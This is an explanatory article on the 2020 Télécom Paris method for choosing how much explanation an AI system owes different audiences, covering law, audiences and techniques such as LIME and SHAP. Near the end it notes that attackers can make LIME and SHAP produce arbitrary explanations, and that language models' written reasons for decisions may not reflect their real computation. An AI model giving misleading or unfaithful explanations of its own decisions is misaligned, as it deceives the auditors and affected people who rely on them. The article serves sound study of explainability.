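# Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation: the 2020 method of Valérie Beaudouin and colleagues

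## The 2020 workshop paper and the terms it uses

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make automated systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Machine learning makes this difficult because a neural network learns its own rules from data and stores them as numbers that mean almost nothing to a human reader. A bank or a hospital can therefore have an accurate prediction without being able to explain it. Computer scientists have developed many techniques for explaining predictions, but there is much less agreement on how much explanation a given system should provide, to whom, and in what form.

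In 2020 nine researchers at Télécom Paris, a French engineering school, proposed a procedure for deciding, case by case, what level of explanation is right. *Identifying the “Right” Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, a four-page workshop paper by Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, summarizes the procedure. The full study is a report by the same nine people, *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (March 2020), which runs to more than forty pages before its references.

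### Publication and authorship

The workshop paper occupies pages 63–66 of volume 2659 of CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series for computer science. The volume, *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on New Foundations for Human-Centered AI*, was edited by Saffiotti, Serafini and Lukowicz (2020) and came out on 31 August 2020. The workshop, NeHuAI, took place on 4 September as part of ECAI, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Its organisers wanted to know what scientific work was still needed for AI to meet the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which include transparency and accountability. According to the programme, *1st International Workshop on New Foundations for Human-Centered AI* (2020), the event ran entirely online, and short papers like this one got a two-minute pitch followed by half an hour of parallel discussion.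 This format is largely why the paper is so compressed.

Beaudouin and colleagues had deposited a preprint in HAL, the French open archive, on 13 March 2020. The long report appeared on the preprint server arXiv the same day, though its title page is now dated 18 March.

The nine come from different fields. Valérie Beaudouin is a sociologist who, according to Télécom Paris, trained first in statistics and economics and then took a doctorate in language sciences. Isabelle Bloch works in applied mathematics and AI, especially spatial reasoning. David Bounie is an economist of digital finance, Stéphan Clémençon an applied mathematician in machine learning, and Florence d'Alché-Buc a computer scientist and applied mathematician. The paper's HAL record lists James Eagan in a research group on design, interaction and visualisation, and Pavlo Mozharovskyi in one on signal processing, statistics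 and learning. Winston Maxwell is a lawyer and former partner at Hogan Lovells. Jayneel Parekh was then a doctoral student working with d'Alché-Buc and Mozharovskyi on models that are interpretable by design.

Their names are listed alphabetically, so Beaudouin's coming first doesn't show who did what, and the method should not be credited to Beaudouin alone. The available clues point to other members of the group. The only contact address in the workshop paper is Bloch's. The long report cites a 2017 book by Maxwell on the cost-benefit analysis of internet regulation for the idea of sorting costs into categories and scoring them. According to Polytechnique Insights, Maxwell and Bounie also co-direct the school's Operational AI Ethics programme, from which both papers came.

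### The gap in the policy documents

By 2019 almost everyone who wrote principles for AI wanted it to be explainable, but their wording was loose. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, lists Microsoft, Google, the World Economic Forum and the draft ethics guidelines for the European Commission as examples. Principle 1.3 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, states that those who deploy or operate AI should give "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", so that the people affected can understand an outcome and challenge it. It does not specify how long or detailed the information should be, or what makes it appropriate to a given context. The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 called in much the same terms for information tailored to the particular context.

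Beaudouin and colleagues started from this vagueness. They observed that one word was covering the very different needs of a search engine user curious about rankings, investigators working out why an autonomous vehicle crashed, a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnostic tool, and an applicant rejected by a university. They concluded that nobody can specify an explanation without first naming the harm or worry it is meant to address. On this view, a regulator who writes "the system must be explainable" has not yet required anything definite.

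Later documents have not settled which level of explanation suits a given situation. When ministers revised the OECD text in May 2024, they specified that people should receive plain information on data sources, factors and logic, but only "where feasible and useful", which leaves the level to whoever applies the text. In philosophy, *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (2025) still focuses on why AI should be explicable and to whom, and leaves for a separate article the question of which kinds of explanation suit which contexts. The Télécom Paris group had tried to answer that question five years earlier.

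### The three steps in outline

The method chooses an explanation in three steps. First, the practitioner examines the context, which Beaudouin and colleagues divide into audience, impact, regulation and operations, to establish why people need an explanation and what good it would do. Second, the practitioner reviews the available techniques to see which explanations are possible. These techniques are either post hoc methods, which explain a finished model from outside, or hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with rules or expert knowledge and can build the explanation into the model. Third, the practitioner decides what to show, in what form and in how much detail, and weighs the costs. Beaudouin and colleagues consider an explanation worth giving only if its total benefits to society exceed its total costs.

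### What the terms mean

Explainability is the ability to make an algorithm, or a decision it has produced, understandable to a human. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "interpretability" as a synonym because, in English, to interpret something is to explain its meaning. Data scientists tend to prefer "interpretability" and policy writers "explainability". Some practitioners use "interpretability" for an expert's understanding of the whole system and "explainability" for an account of one decision that an ordinary user can follow. Beaudouin and colleagues make the same distinction but use different terms for it.

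A global explanation describes how the system works as a whole. Beaudouin and colleagues compare it to a car's user manual, which covers what the machine does and its limits. It may also need to cover how the model learned and, above all, the objective function, which is the quantity that the learning process is designed to maximise or minimise. A local explanation describes why the system produced one particular decision. For example, a bank gives a global explanation when it publishes a description of its credit-scoring system. That description may be of very little help to a customer who wants to know why the bank turned down a particular application, because the customer needs a local explanation.

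Both documents say that local explainability is also known as "post hoc" explainability. Some of the literature also equates the two terms, but this is a mistake that can mislead a practitioner. "Local" refers to what is being explained, a single decision, while "post hoc" refers to how the explanation is produced, after training and from outside the model. The two often go together, but an explanation can be post hoc and global, as when an analyst collects a finished neural network's outputs over thousands of cases and fits one small decision tree that imitates them all. An explanation can also be local without being post hoc. If the model is itself a small decision tree, anyone can explain a single decision by following the branches. The long report's own survey includes another example, neural networks that compute a fresh set of readable weights for each input and so explain individual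 decisions from within. The workshop paper describes post hoc methods as approximating the functioning of a black-box model, without restricting them to single decisions. Someone who took the equation literally might wrongly conclude that a legal duty to explain individual decisions is a duty to buy a post hoc tool.

Beaudouin and colleagues treat transparency as a broader concept than explainability. Transparency includes access to raw information, whether or not anyone can understand it. Explainability, which they call a "value-added component" of transparency, involves turning that information into something a human can understand. Both are means to traceability, the ability to find out which factors went into a decision, and auditability, the ability to examine the system thoroughly. These in turn support accountability, which means that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer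 for how the system behaves. Tracing and auditing generally depend on decision logs, which are stored records of individual decisions and the data behind them.

Some writers treat transparency as part of explainability, while the European Commission placed explainability and traceability under transparency. In the long report, Beaudouin and colleagues acknowledge these differences and consider them unimportant except as a sign that the field has no settled vocabulary. That seems right for most purposes, but their own ordering makes explanation depend on the audience even before the first step of the method, a useful consequence they don't spell out. If explanation means making information understandable, then source code is an explanation for an engineer who can read it but only disclosure for a loan applicant who can't.

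### The workshop paper against the long report

| Matter | Long report | Workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| Four contextual factors | Late, in the chapter on economics | Near the start, in almost the same words |
| Options for what to show | Scattered through text and diagrams | Two lists, one global and one local |
| Law | A chapter of statutes and court cases | Two paragraphs |
| Seven costs | A short discussion of each | One sentence each |
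| Techniques | A survey with strengths and weaknesses | A short list of names and types |
| History | From the 1970s to 2016 | None |
| Glossary | An appendix of competing definitions | None |
| Who makes the assessment and who reviews it | Part of a chapter on governance | None |

The workshop paper is in some ways better than the long report for someone who wants to use the method. The long report surveys techniques before giving the full list of contextual factors, although the authors recommend starting with context. The workshop paper covers context, techniques and output in the order the method uses them, and its two lists of options can serve as a checklist. It also has separate sections on operational reasons for explaining, such as safety certification, and on legal reasons. Télécom Paris announced the paper as a summary with "further clarifications", and the reordering does make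 the method clearer.

A practitioner hardly needs the missing history, but it helps correct the idea that the problem began with deep learning. By the 1970s and 1980s, rule-based expert systems were so complicated that computer scientists were studying how to explain them to users. Beaudouin and colleagues date the revival of interest to 2016 and attribute it to deep learning, the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and industrial demand for safety-critical systems.

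More importantly, the four-page paper leaves out the technical survey and, with it, the warning that a post hoc explanation is an educated guess, with no guarantee that it matches what the model does. Someone who reads only the four pages learns that such methods approximate the model, but not how badly they may do so. The paper also omits the chapter on governance, so the method has steps but no one is assigned to carry them out, or to check the work of a company that has a strong incentive to find explanation too expensive.

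The economic test also changed. In the long report, Beaudouin and colleagues define the ideal explanation as the one with the largest net social benefit, meaning social benefits minus social costs. In the workshop paper, they ask only that net social benefit "should remain positive", although they still speak of an "optimal level" in the introduction. A one-line reason and a ten-page dossier might both pass this weaker test, which then gives no way to choose between them. Finding the right level, rather than an acceptable one, therefore requires the rule in the long report.

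The legal summary misspells SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, as "SyLI". Both documents also cite the EU regulation on online platforms as 2018/1150, but the correct number is 2019/1150. Maxwell and Bertrand's slides for a 2021 talk, *Identifying the ‘right’ level of explainability*, use the correct name for the Dutch system and link to the correct regulation.

The workshop paper shortens the long report and leaves out nearly all of its sociology. In the long report, the authors write that context depends on "law, economics and sociology". In the corresponding sentence of the workshop paper, it depends on the regulatory environment and a cost-benefit analysis, and they describe their approach as technical, legal and economic. This difference shouldn't be overstated, because the long report's abstract has the same three-part description and the report has no chapter on sociology either.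 But the workshop paper also omits the report's remarks on how people's reliance on a system changes as they get used to it, including the point that users may trust a system too much because it has become more reliable. Sociology is Beaudouin's discipline, so its absence from the paper's description of the approach is one more reason not to treat the method as Beaudouin's own.

### An untried method

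The published version ends with a sentence that the March preprint lacks, possibly added at a reviewer's request. In it, Beaudouin and colleagues leave applying the three steps to "realistic and concrete problems" for future work, which would show whether the method is feasible and how valuable it is. They had argued for the procedure and illustrated parts of it, but had not yet taken a real system through all three steps. Maxwell and Bertrand's 2021 slides add material on the cognitive biases of people who receive explanations, and a sample letter refusing credit, but do not include a full trial of the method.

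The research portal of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, to which Télécom Paris belongs, lists seven citations of the workshop paper in Scopus, a large database of academic literature. This count excludes citations of the long report. Télécom Paris still presents the three steps on its programme's website as the way to find the right level of explanation.

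## Step one: who needs the explanation, what is at stake and what the law requires

Beaudouin and colleagues pose a few questions for each of the four contextual factors, and some of them have since reworked this step in more detail.

### Audience

The practitioner asks who will receive the explanation, how much they know and how much time they have. In the long report, Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car that does not slow down for a cyclist. After a crash, an engineer needs a "black box" record of the car's decision-making, detailed enough to show which part of the system failed. As the car approaches the cyclist, the driver supervising it has no time to study such a record. The driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist, because the driver must then intervene.

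People with more expertise don't always have more time to read an explanation. A radiologist with a long list of scans is an expert but has little time for each one, while someone refused a loan is probably a layperson but may have weeks to study the reasons. A rule that gives experts the detail and everyone else a summary could be wrong in both cases.

Maxwell and Bertrand's 2021 slides include a scale from the ACPR, the French financial supervisor, that runs from simple to exhaustive explanations. Its four levels are observation (what does the system do?), justification (why does it give this result?), approximation (how does it get there?) and replication (does it work well?). The right level depends on the audience and the risk, so a single credit model may need explanations at several levels.

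### Impact

The practitioner asks what harm the system could do and how an explanation might help. Beaudouin and colleagues contrast a music recommender with the image recognition in a self-driving car. A bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of the listener's time, while a misread image can kill someone. If investigators find out why the image was misread, they can establish responsibility and help prevent another crash. The higher the impact, the more an explanation is generally worth, and the more cost it can justify.

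Practitioners can easily forget to ask how the explanation would help. In the car example, it helps investigators after the crash but would do nothing for a passenger during it. A high impact therefore justifies keeping good records for investigators, but it does not mean that everyone needs a detailed explanation. Impact also depends on whose interests the practitioner counts. The music recommender matters little to a listener, but it may matter a great deal to a musician whose income depends on it.

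A model's complexity is a poor guide to how much explanation people need. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* reproduces a table from the Bank for International Settlements that rates the two separately. Document summarisation has high model complexity but a low need for explanation, and financial forecasting is the reverse. Credit underwriting rates high on both.

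### Operations

Operational factors are reasons to explain a system even when no law requires it. For example, the maker of a safety-critical system may have to explain how it works before a certifier will allow it onto the market. Another factor is user trust. A radiologist can do more with a diagnosis if the system also gives information that puts it in a clinical context. Explanations also help developers find faults before and after release.

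Developers need this help because they often judge a model by its average accuracy, which can hide serious weaknesses. A diagnostic model that is wrong about every patient in a group making up 4% of the test data, but right about everyone else, still scores 96%. Average accuracy can also mislead when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. The long report mentions an image classifier that mistakes a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. If the wolves in the test data also stand in snow, the score will not reveal the problem, but an explanation that highlights the snow might.

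Ordinary software verification is not much help with this. Engineers normally check a program against a precise and complete specification of what it should do. Developers use a neural network to recognise pedestrians because they can't state in rules what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so nobody can write such a specification for it. Some models also keep learning after release, so the version in use may differ from the one engineers tested.

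Beaudouin and colleagues add that neural networks are non-deterministic, which is imprecise. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. The uncertainty is about how it will behave on untested inputs, and explaining the tested cases does not remove that uncertainty.

Operational needs and legal duties may require the same tools, but customers won't necessarily demand every explanation that society needs. Hidden discrimination or lost privacy often harms people who neither make nor buy the system. Beaudouin and colleagues therefore argue that regulation is necessary to produce enough explanation.

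### Regulation of public bodies

The regulatory questions are which rules apply and which fundamental rights are at stake. Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish between public bodies and private firms. A public body must generally give reasons for its decisions so that people can challenge them. In the United States, this duty comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. In Europe, it comes from rights such as good administration and an effective remedy, and from the principle of proportionality, which bars the state from interfering with rights more than its aim justifies.

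In 2017 a federal court in Texas considered an algorithm that Houston's school district used to score teachers. The judge found that teachers could not check their scores for errors without replicating them, which would require the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. The long report treats the case as establishing a constitutional right to explanation, but the judge only allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial, and the parties then settled. The judge also indicated that the proper remedy for a secret algorithm was to stop using it for such decisions, which would leave the vendor's trade secrets intact.

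The Hague District Court went further in February 2020. It ruled against SyRI, which the Dutch government used to predict who was likely to commit social security fraud. People could not challenge risk reports that nobody had explained to them, and the judges could not check whether the system discriminated, so they needed an explanation too. The long report says the court applied the EU's proportionality test, but the court based its ruling on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and also binds countries outside the EU. The Dutch government did not appeal.

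The Supreme Court of Wisconsin was less demanding in the 2016 Loomis case. A judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, before passing sentence. The court accepted this without disclosure of the source code because the judge had relied almost entirely on other facts. But it required such scores to carry a written warning about the population the tool was based on and about studies that had found it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk. The warning is a global explanation, meant to make judges more sceptical of the scores.

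French law is stricter. Someone who receives an individual decision based even partly on an algorithm can ask the administration how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to that person, and which operations it carried out. In 2018 the Constitutional Council added that an authority must be able to explain a decision "in detail and in an intelligible form" if it leaves that decision entirely to an algorithm. The Council also ruled out algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control.

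Beaudouin and colleagues conclude that French authorities can hardly use certain neural networks for individual decisions without a robust explanation tool. Even a good tool might not be enough, because many post hoc methods produce weights for a simple substitute model, while the law requires the parameters and weights of the processing itself.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2022 in a case on screening air passengers for terrorist risk. In *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a study for the regulation think tank CERRE, Winston Maxwell and the computer scientist Bruno Dumas read the judgment as a ban on machine learning for this purpose. The judgment's wording is somewhat narrower, since it excludes self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria without human review. But the court also objected that opacity could prevent people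 from understanding why a system had flagged a passenger. Both the passenger and the official who checks the alert need to know the reason.

### Regulation of private firms

A private firm has no general duty to explain its decisions. In the long report's example, a grocery shop does not have to say why it has stopped selling a brand of crisps. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, a duty usually arises when a firm dominates its market or when users have to trust or depend on it. In December 2019 the French competition authority fined Google €150 million, partly because Google's terms were unclear.

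The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation applies similar reasoning to online platforms that are not dominant. A booking site, for example, must give hotels a "reasoned description" of the "main parameters" that determine their ranking, in plain language and with enough substance to help them improve their listings. The site does not have to reveal trade secrets or details that would help anyone manipulate the results.

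The GDPR fits this account less well. Its duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" depends on how seriously an automated decision affects someone, regardless of the firm's market position. The EU's Court of Justice clarified that phrase in a 2025 ruling on credit scoring. American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used an algorithm.

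### The law in December 2026

Several of the bills in the long report have since become law or failed. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 lapsed at the end of that Congress. In 2021, France passed its rule requiring doctors to tell patients when they use an AI system. The EU's directive on platform work, adopted in 2024, entitles workers to an explanation of individual decisions that automated systems make or support. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement it.

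The largest change is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Maxwell and Dumas had criticised the Commission's draft for specifying global explanations in great detail but saying very little about local ones. Article 86 of the final text gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's special rules on automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

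The list of high-risk uses is fairly short. In finance, it mainly covers creditworthiness assessments for individuals and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, according to Beau (2025) in *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*. Anti-money-laundering systems are not on the list, although banks that use them remain subject to financial regulation.

Article 86 originally fell under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amending regulation known as the AI omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

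Article 86 is in the Act's section on remedies, not in the chapter that contains those requirements, which suggests that the right has applied since August 2026. A firm might reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Anyone who depends on the answer should check the dates in the amended Article 113, using a marked-up text such as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The cautious course is to prepare explanations now.

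The GDPR has not changed yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate omnibus that would reword the GDPR's article on automated decisions. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they must still settle the text with the European Parliament. The Commission's proposal would also repeal most of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which still applies to platforms until a repeal becomes law. Even after a repeal, many platforms would have to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires it.

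### Purposes and moments

By 2023 there were so many of these rules that Maxwell and Dumas tried to sort them by what each explanation is for. They found five purposes:

- **Contesting a decision**, as under the GDPR.
- **Empowering people and correcting imbalances of information**, as when a hotel learns how to improve its ranking.
- **Controlling how a system performs**, which requires its provider to disclose its limits.
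- **Evaluating an individual result**, as when an official checks an alert before acting on it.
- **Transparency of public administration.**

They also identify four audiences: data science teams, the people who operate the system, the people or businesses it affects, and the regulators, judges or auditors who examine it. Finally, they distinguish four operational contexts. "Operational" here refers to when someone needs the explanation, whereas in the 2020 papers it referred to practical reasons for explaining a system, such as certification.

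| Operational context | Main recipient | Time available | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Data scientists | Plenty | Find and correct faults |
| Human on the loop | Operator monitoring the system | Very little | Notice a problem and stop the system |
| Human in the loop | Operator checking each output | Very little | Accept or reject one result |
| Challenge or investigation afterwards | Affected person, regulator, judge or auditor | More | Contest the decision or find out what happened |

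This classification makes the first step easier to apply. In the car example, the driver is on the loop while the engineer is investigating afterwards, and the table shows why their needs differ so much. The list of purposes also helps, because one person may need different explanations for different purposes. A delivery rider who wants better shifts needs to know which behaviour the platform rewards. If the platform suspends the same rider, they need the specific reason and the data behind it. Knowing the rider's expertise and free time would not reveal this difference.

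Maxwell and Dumas leave purposes such as improving a model out of the classification because they expect the market to serve those purposes. A developer still has to consider them separately, under the operations factor.

### Supervisors as an audience

Banks use AI to look for signs of money laundering, and several kinds of people need to understand the results. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, a 2021 study of banks and supervisory authorities, found that the banks regarded their own investigators as the most important recipients of explanations. These investigators are trained to work with the model's output, such as the features that contributed most to an alert, and generally leave its quality to other staff. A supervisor needs a different explanation because they have to decide whether the bank is obeying the law.

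Bertrand, Eagan and colleagues (2024), in *AI is Entering Regulated Territory*, studied that need directly. Astrid Bertrand, James Eagan and Winston Maxwell, who had already worked on explanations at Télécom Paris, wrote the paper with Joshua Brand. They held workshops with 13 anti-money-laundering supervisors and 6 banking professionals, built around scenarios in which a bank uses AI. Bertrand (2023), in *Quel degré de contrôle* ("What degree of control"), had described the aim as finding out what transparency, explanations and governance a bank would need to justify its use of AI in an audit. This was a practical problem because banks were moving from tools that follow fixed rules to tools that give probabilities.

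Bertrand and colleagues used the discussions and an analysis of the compliance rules to identify the legal obligations that conflict with opaque AI. From this they derived seven needs that supervisors have for "model justifiability". An explanation might show that a large cash deposit triggered an alert, but to justify the model, the bank has to show that relying on it is compatible with its legal duties. Bertrand and colleagues treat explanations as evidence for that argument, so explanations have to be reliable.

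This adds to the audience factor as the 2020 papers define it. A practitioner may know that a supervisor has expertise and time without knowing that the supervisor will use the explanation to judge the bank. The practitioner should also ask what the recipient has to decide and whether the recipient has reason to doubt the organisation providing the explanation. A group of 19 people is large enough to reveal needs that designers had overlooked, but too small to show how common those needs are among supervisors elsewhere.

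### How the step goes wrong

The most obvious mistake is to write one explanation for several audiences. Beau, the first deputy governor of the Banque de France, distinguishes three audiences for a financial firm's explanations. Staff who use a system every day need to understand it well enough that they neither trust it blindly nor distrust it in general. Controllers and auditors need more technical detail to assess its performance and compliance, while customers need an explanation of the decision or offer they have received. If a bank puts all this in one document, customers will probably stop reading, and auditors may still need more detail.

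An explanation can also satisfy the supervisor without helping the customer. Bertrand describes a study of Robex, an experimental online adviser for life insurance. French insurers must explain why a contract suits the customer, and supervisors thought explanations based on the customer's characteristics were appropriate for this duty. Customers cared more about whether they could understand the advice, and many knew little about finance.

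Bertrand tested such explanations on 256 paid participants, in eight groups of 32. Each participant received either a correct or an incorrect recommendation, with no explanation or with one given as a fixed graphic, an adjustable graphic or a conversation. The explanations did little to help people understand the recommendation or judge how far to trust it. Participants understood incorrect recommendations less well but did not necessarily reject them, and the conversational version increased their trust. Maxwell and Dumas go further, concluding from the published study that people who received explanations made more bad decisions than those who did not.

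These results also show that it is dangerous to treat user trust as a goal in itself, as the operations factor might lead a company to do. If the recommendation is wrong, an explanation that increases trust makes the customer worse off. A practitioner who writes "customer, layperson, ten minutes" under audience has answered all the questions in the workshop paper but has not yet specified that the customer must be able to recognise bad advice.

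## Steps two and three: choosing a technique and what to show

Once the practitioner knows who needs an explanation and why, the second step is to find out which explanations are technically possible. Beaudouin and colleagues name three post hoc methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and saliency maps) and several kinds of hybrid AI.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain a single prediction by any model. LIME needs only to feed inputs to the model and read its outputs. One of their examples is a classifier that decides whether a newsgroup message is about atheism or Christianity. To explain one decision, LIME goes through five steps:

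1. It describes the message in a form people can read, as a list of the words it contains.
2. It makes many altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original message.
5. It fits a simple model to these results, usually a weighted sum of a few words. The weights are the explanation.

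Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

f is the model to be explained, and π measures how close each altered copy is to the original. L is the error of the imitation. To calculate it, LIME squares the difference between the outputs of f and g for each copy, multiplies it by the closeness π and adds up the results. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of words with a non-zero weight or the depth of a decision tree. Without Ω, the best imitation might use hundreds of words, too many for anyone to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of words.

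The newsgroup classifier correctly classified 94% of the test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. This pattern was a quirk of the data, so relying on it would not help the classifier elsewhere.

Ribeiro and colleagues also point out where LIME fails. For images, it hides patches of similar pixels instead of words. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, the reason isn't in any particular patch, so LIME cannot express it. A simple g may also fit f badly if f is complicated even close to the original input.

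### Kernel SHAP and saliency maps

Kernel SHAP also hides parts of the input and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, but it chooses the weights so that the result approximates Shapley values. In game theory, these values divide a team's earnings according to what each member adds, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. Once the analyst has decided what "hiding" a feature means, only one set of values is correct, and Kernel SHAP estimates it from a sample. That makes its results easier to defend to an auditor than LIME's, which depend on how the analyst defines closeness.

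A saliency map shows which pixels of an image the output is most sensitive to. The basic version calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This requires access to the neural network's internals, so a hospital could not do it with a vendor's closed system. The workshop paper groups saliency maps with methods that use "a separate explanation model", but the basic version has no second model. The basic version measures only sensitivity to tiny changes, so it may reveal little about what would happen if someone covered a whole region of the image.

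### How well the explanations match the model

Beaudouin and colleagues give two reasons in the long report why a post hoc explanation may not match the model. LIME and Kernel SHAP often work from a simplified version of the input, and they have no access to the model's internal calculations. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses an established distinction between a plausible explanation, which seems reasonable to a human reader, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. A common test of faithfulness is to hide the features that the explanation highlights. If the prediction barely changes, the explanation probably highlights the wrong ones.

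In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, in which they knew the right answer. They trained a model on a health survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. The model was transparent, meaning that its structure shows exactly how much each factor matters, but they applied Kernel SHAP and LIME to it as if it were a black box. With 500 samples, Kernel SHAP ranked the factors in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME's correlation levelled off at about 0.63 however many samples it had, and its ten strongest factors included only about six of the true top ten. These rankings describe the model as a whole, so the errors for a single patient could be larger or smaller.

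Results also vary with the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness test in 6% of cases on California house prices. On wine quality, which the models predicted from 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. Both still did far better than random explanations. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested 100 cases from a small text model and found SHAP and LIME more faithful than random explanations and than removing one word at a time.

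Explanations can also change when the prediction does not. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined the effect of grouping numbers such as ages into broad bands. With three bands, SHAP's explanations typically shifted by about 5% of the total importance, enough to reorder factors in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bands, LIME's shifts were no larger than the differences between two runs of LIME on the same case. The top factors stayed the same throughout.

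The top few factors are therefore the safest thing to show, although a stable list can still be wrong. Exact weights are harder to justify, because a hospital that tells a patient "blood pressure: 23%" is claiming more precision than these methods have. Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites a 2020 demonstration by Slack and colleagues that an attacker can make LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations, so a supervisor with reason to distrust a firm should not rely on the firm's own LIME or SHAP charts.

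The 2020 papers do not cover language models that write out reasons for their own decisions. These reasons are easy to read but may not match the calculation behind the decision, so they can serve as a local explanation only if someone tests them. Suppose a model writes that it rejected an insurance claim because a receipt was missing. A tester can add the receipt and run the case again. If the model still rejects the claim, the missing receipt was not the deciding reason. If it accepts the claim, the receipt mattered, though the model may have left out other factors.

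### Hybrid AI and the forecast

Hybrid AI builds human knowledge into the system to avoid the problem. Experts can use their knowledge to structure the input data before the model receives it. The closest example in the long report is a medical image, where medical knowledge is used to direct the network to the part that matters.

On the output side, experts can write rules that filter what the model produces. If the filter blocks an output, the rule explains the block but not why the network produced that output.

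One approach inside the model starts with a network whose structure reflects rules written by experts. Engineers train the network on data to refine the rules, then extract the revised rules in a form people can read. The long report also describes genetic fuzzy logic, which researchers have proposed for air combat. Engineers give the system a dictionary of permitted rules, and it learns from data which of them to use in each situation but can never take an action outside the dictionary.

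In the workshop paper, Beaudouin and colleagues expected the conflict between explainability and performance to become "less acute" as technical solutions moved towards hybrid AI. The conflict now looks mild for data in tables, but hybrid AI is not the reason. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared their transparent model with nine others, including neural networks. When they compared a person who had had a heart attack with one who had not, their model gave the first a higher score 84.3% of the time, against 84.4% for the best model. It also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the best model took 19 minutes. The transparent model was not a hybrid, because it learned everything from data and contained no expert rules. Similar models had been matching black-box models on clinical data in tables since about 2015, so the conflict was probably already mild for such data when the workshop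 paper appeared.

Beaudouin and colleagues also predicted that explainability would become part of performance, and the same study gives that prediction some support. The transparent model missed more heart attacks among women than among men, by about 13 percentage points. The researchers reduced the gap to about one point by editing the model directly. However, setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, even for an opaque model.

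This leaves open how to explain models that work on images and text, which do not come as a short list of meaningful factors. In a 2023 CERRE study, Maxwell and Dumas described explanation techniques as trying to catch up with increasingly complex models.

### What to show about the whole system

In the third step, the practitioner chooses from two lists of outputs. The first contains global explanations.

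| Output | Who can use it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| User's manual | Operators, customers and regulators | Too general to explain one decision |
| Source code | Experts in a lawsuit or accident investigation | Most people can't read it, and it may contain trade secrets |
| Training data, or a description of it | Auditors looking for gaps or bias | A full copy may expose personal data |
| Objective function | Regulators, and users who want to know what the system aims for | The goal alone does not show how well the system achieves it |
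| Known biases, weaknesses and warnings | People who act on the output, such as doctors and judges | Covers only the faults that someone has found |

The manual is the place to start because it can include a plain version of most of the others. The long report suggests covering the system's purpose, the conditions in which it works and its expected accuracy. The manual should be more detailed for riskier systems, but less detailed where the information would help people cheat. Writing that the system uses a neural network to approximate a complicated function is not enough.

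The objective function, which defines what an algorithm is designed to optimise, is important even to people without technical knowledge. For example, it matters a great deal to a video site's viewers whether its algorithm is designed to maximise the time people spend watching or how satisfied they say they are afterwards. They don't need to know how the algorithm learns from its errors.

Source code reveals only part of how a neural network works, because it mostly describes how to run and train the network, and what the network has learned is in its weights.

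### What to show about one decision

The second list, of local explanations, begins with "what if" tools, which let people change an input and see whether the decision changes. They give counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to change for the outcome to be different. These tools rerun the real model, so they show its actual outputs rather than an approximation, which is a considerable advantage over LIME. The long report recommends them especially for things people can control, such as their income. Asking "What if I were male?" is also useful because it may expose discrimination.

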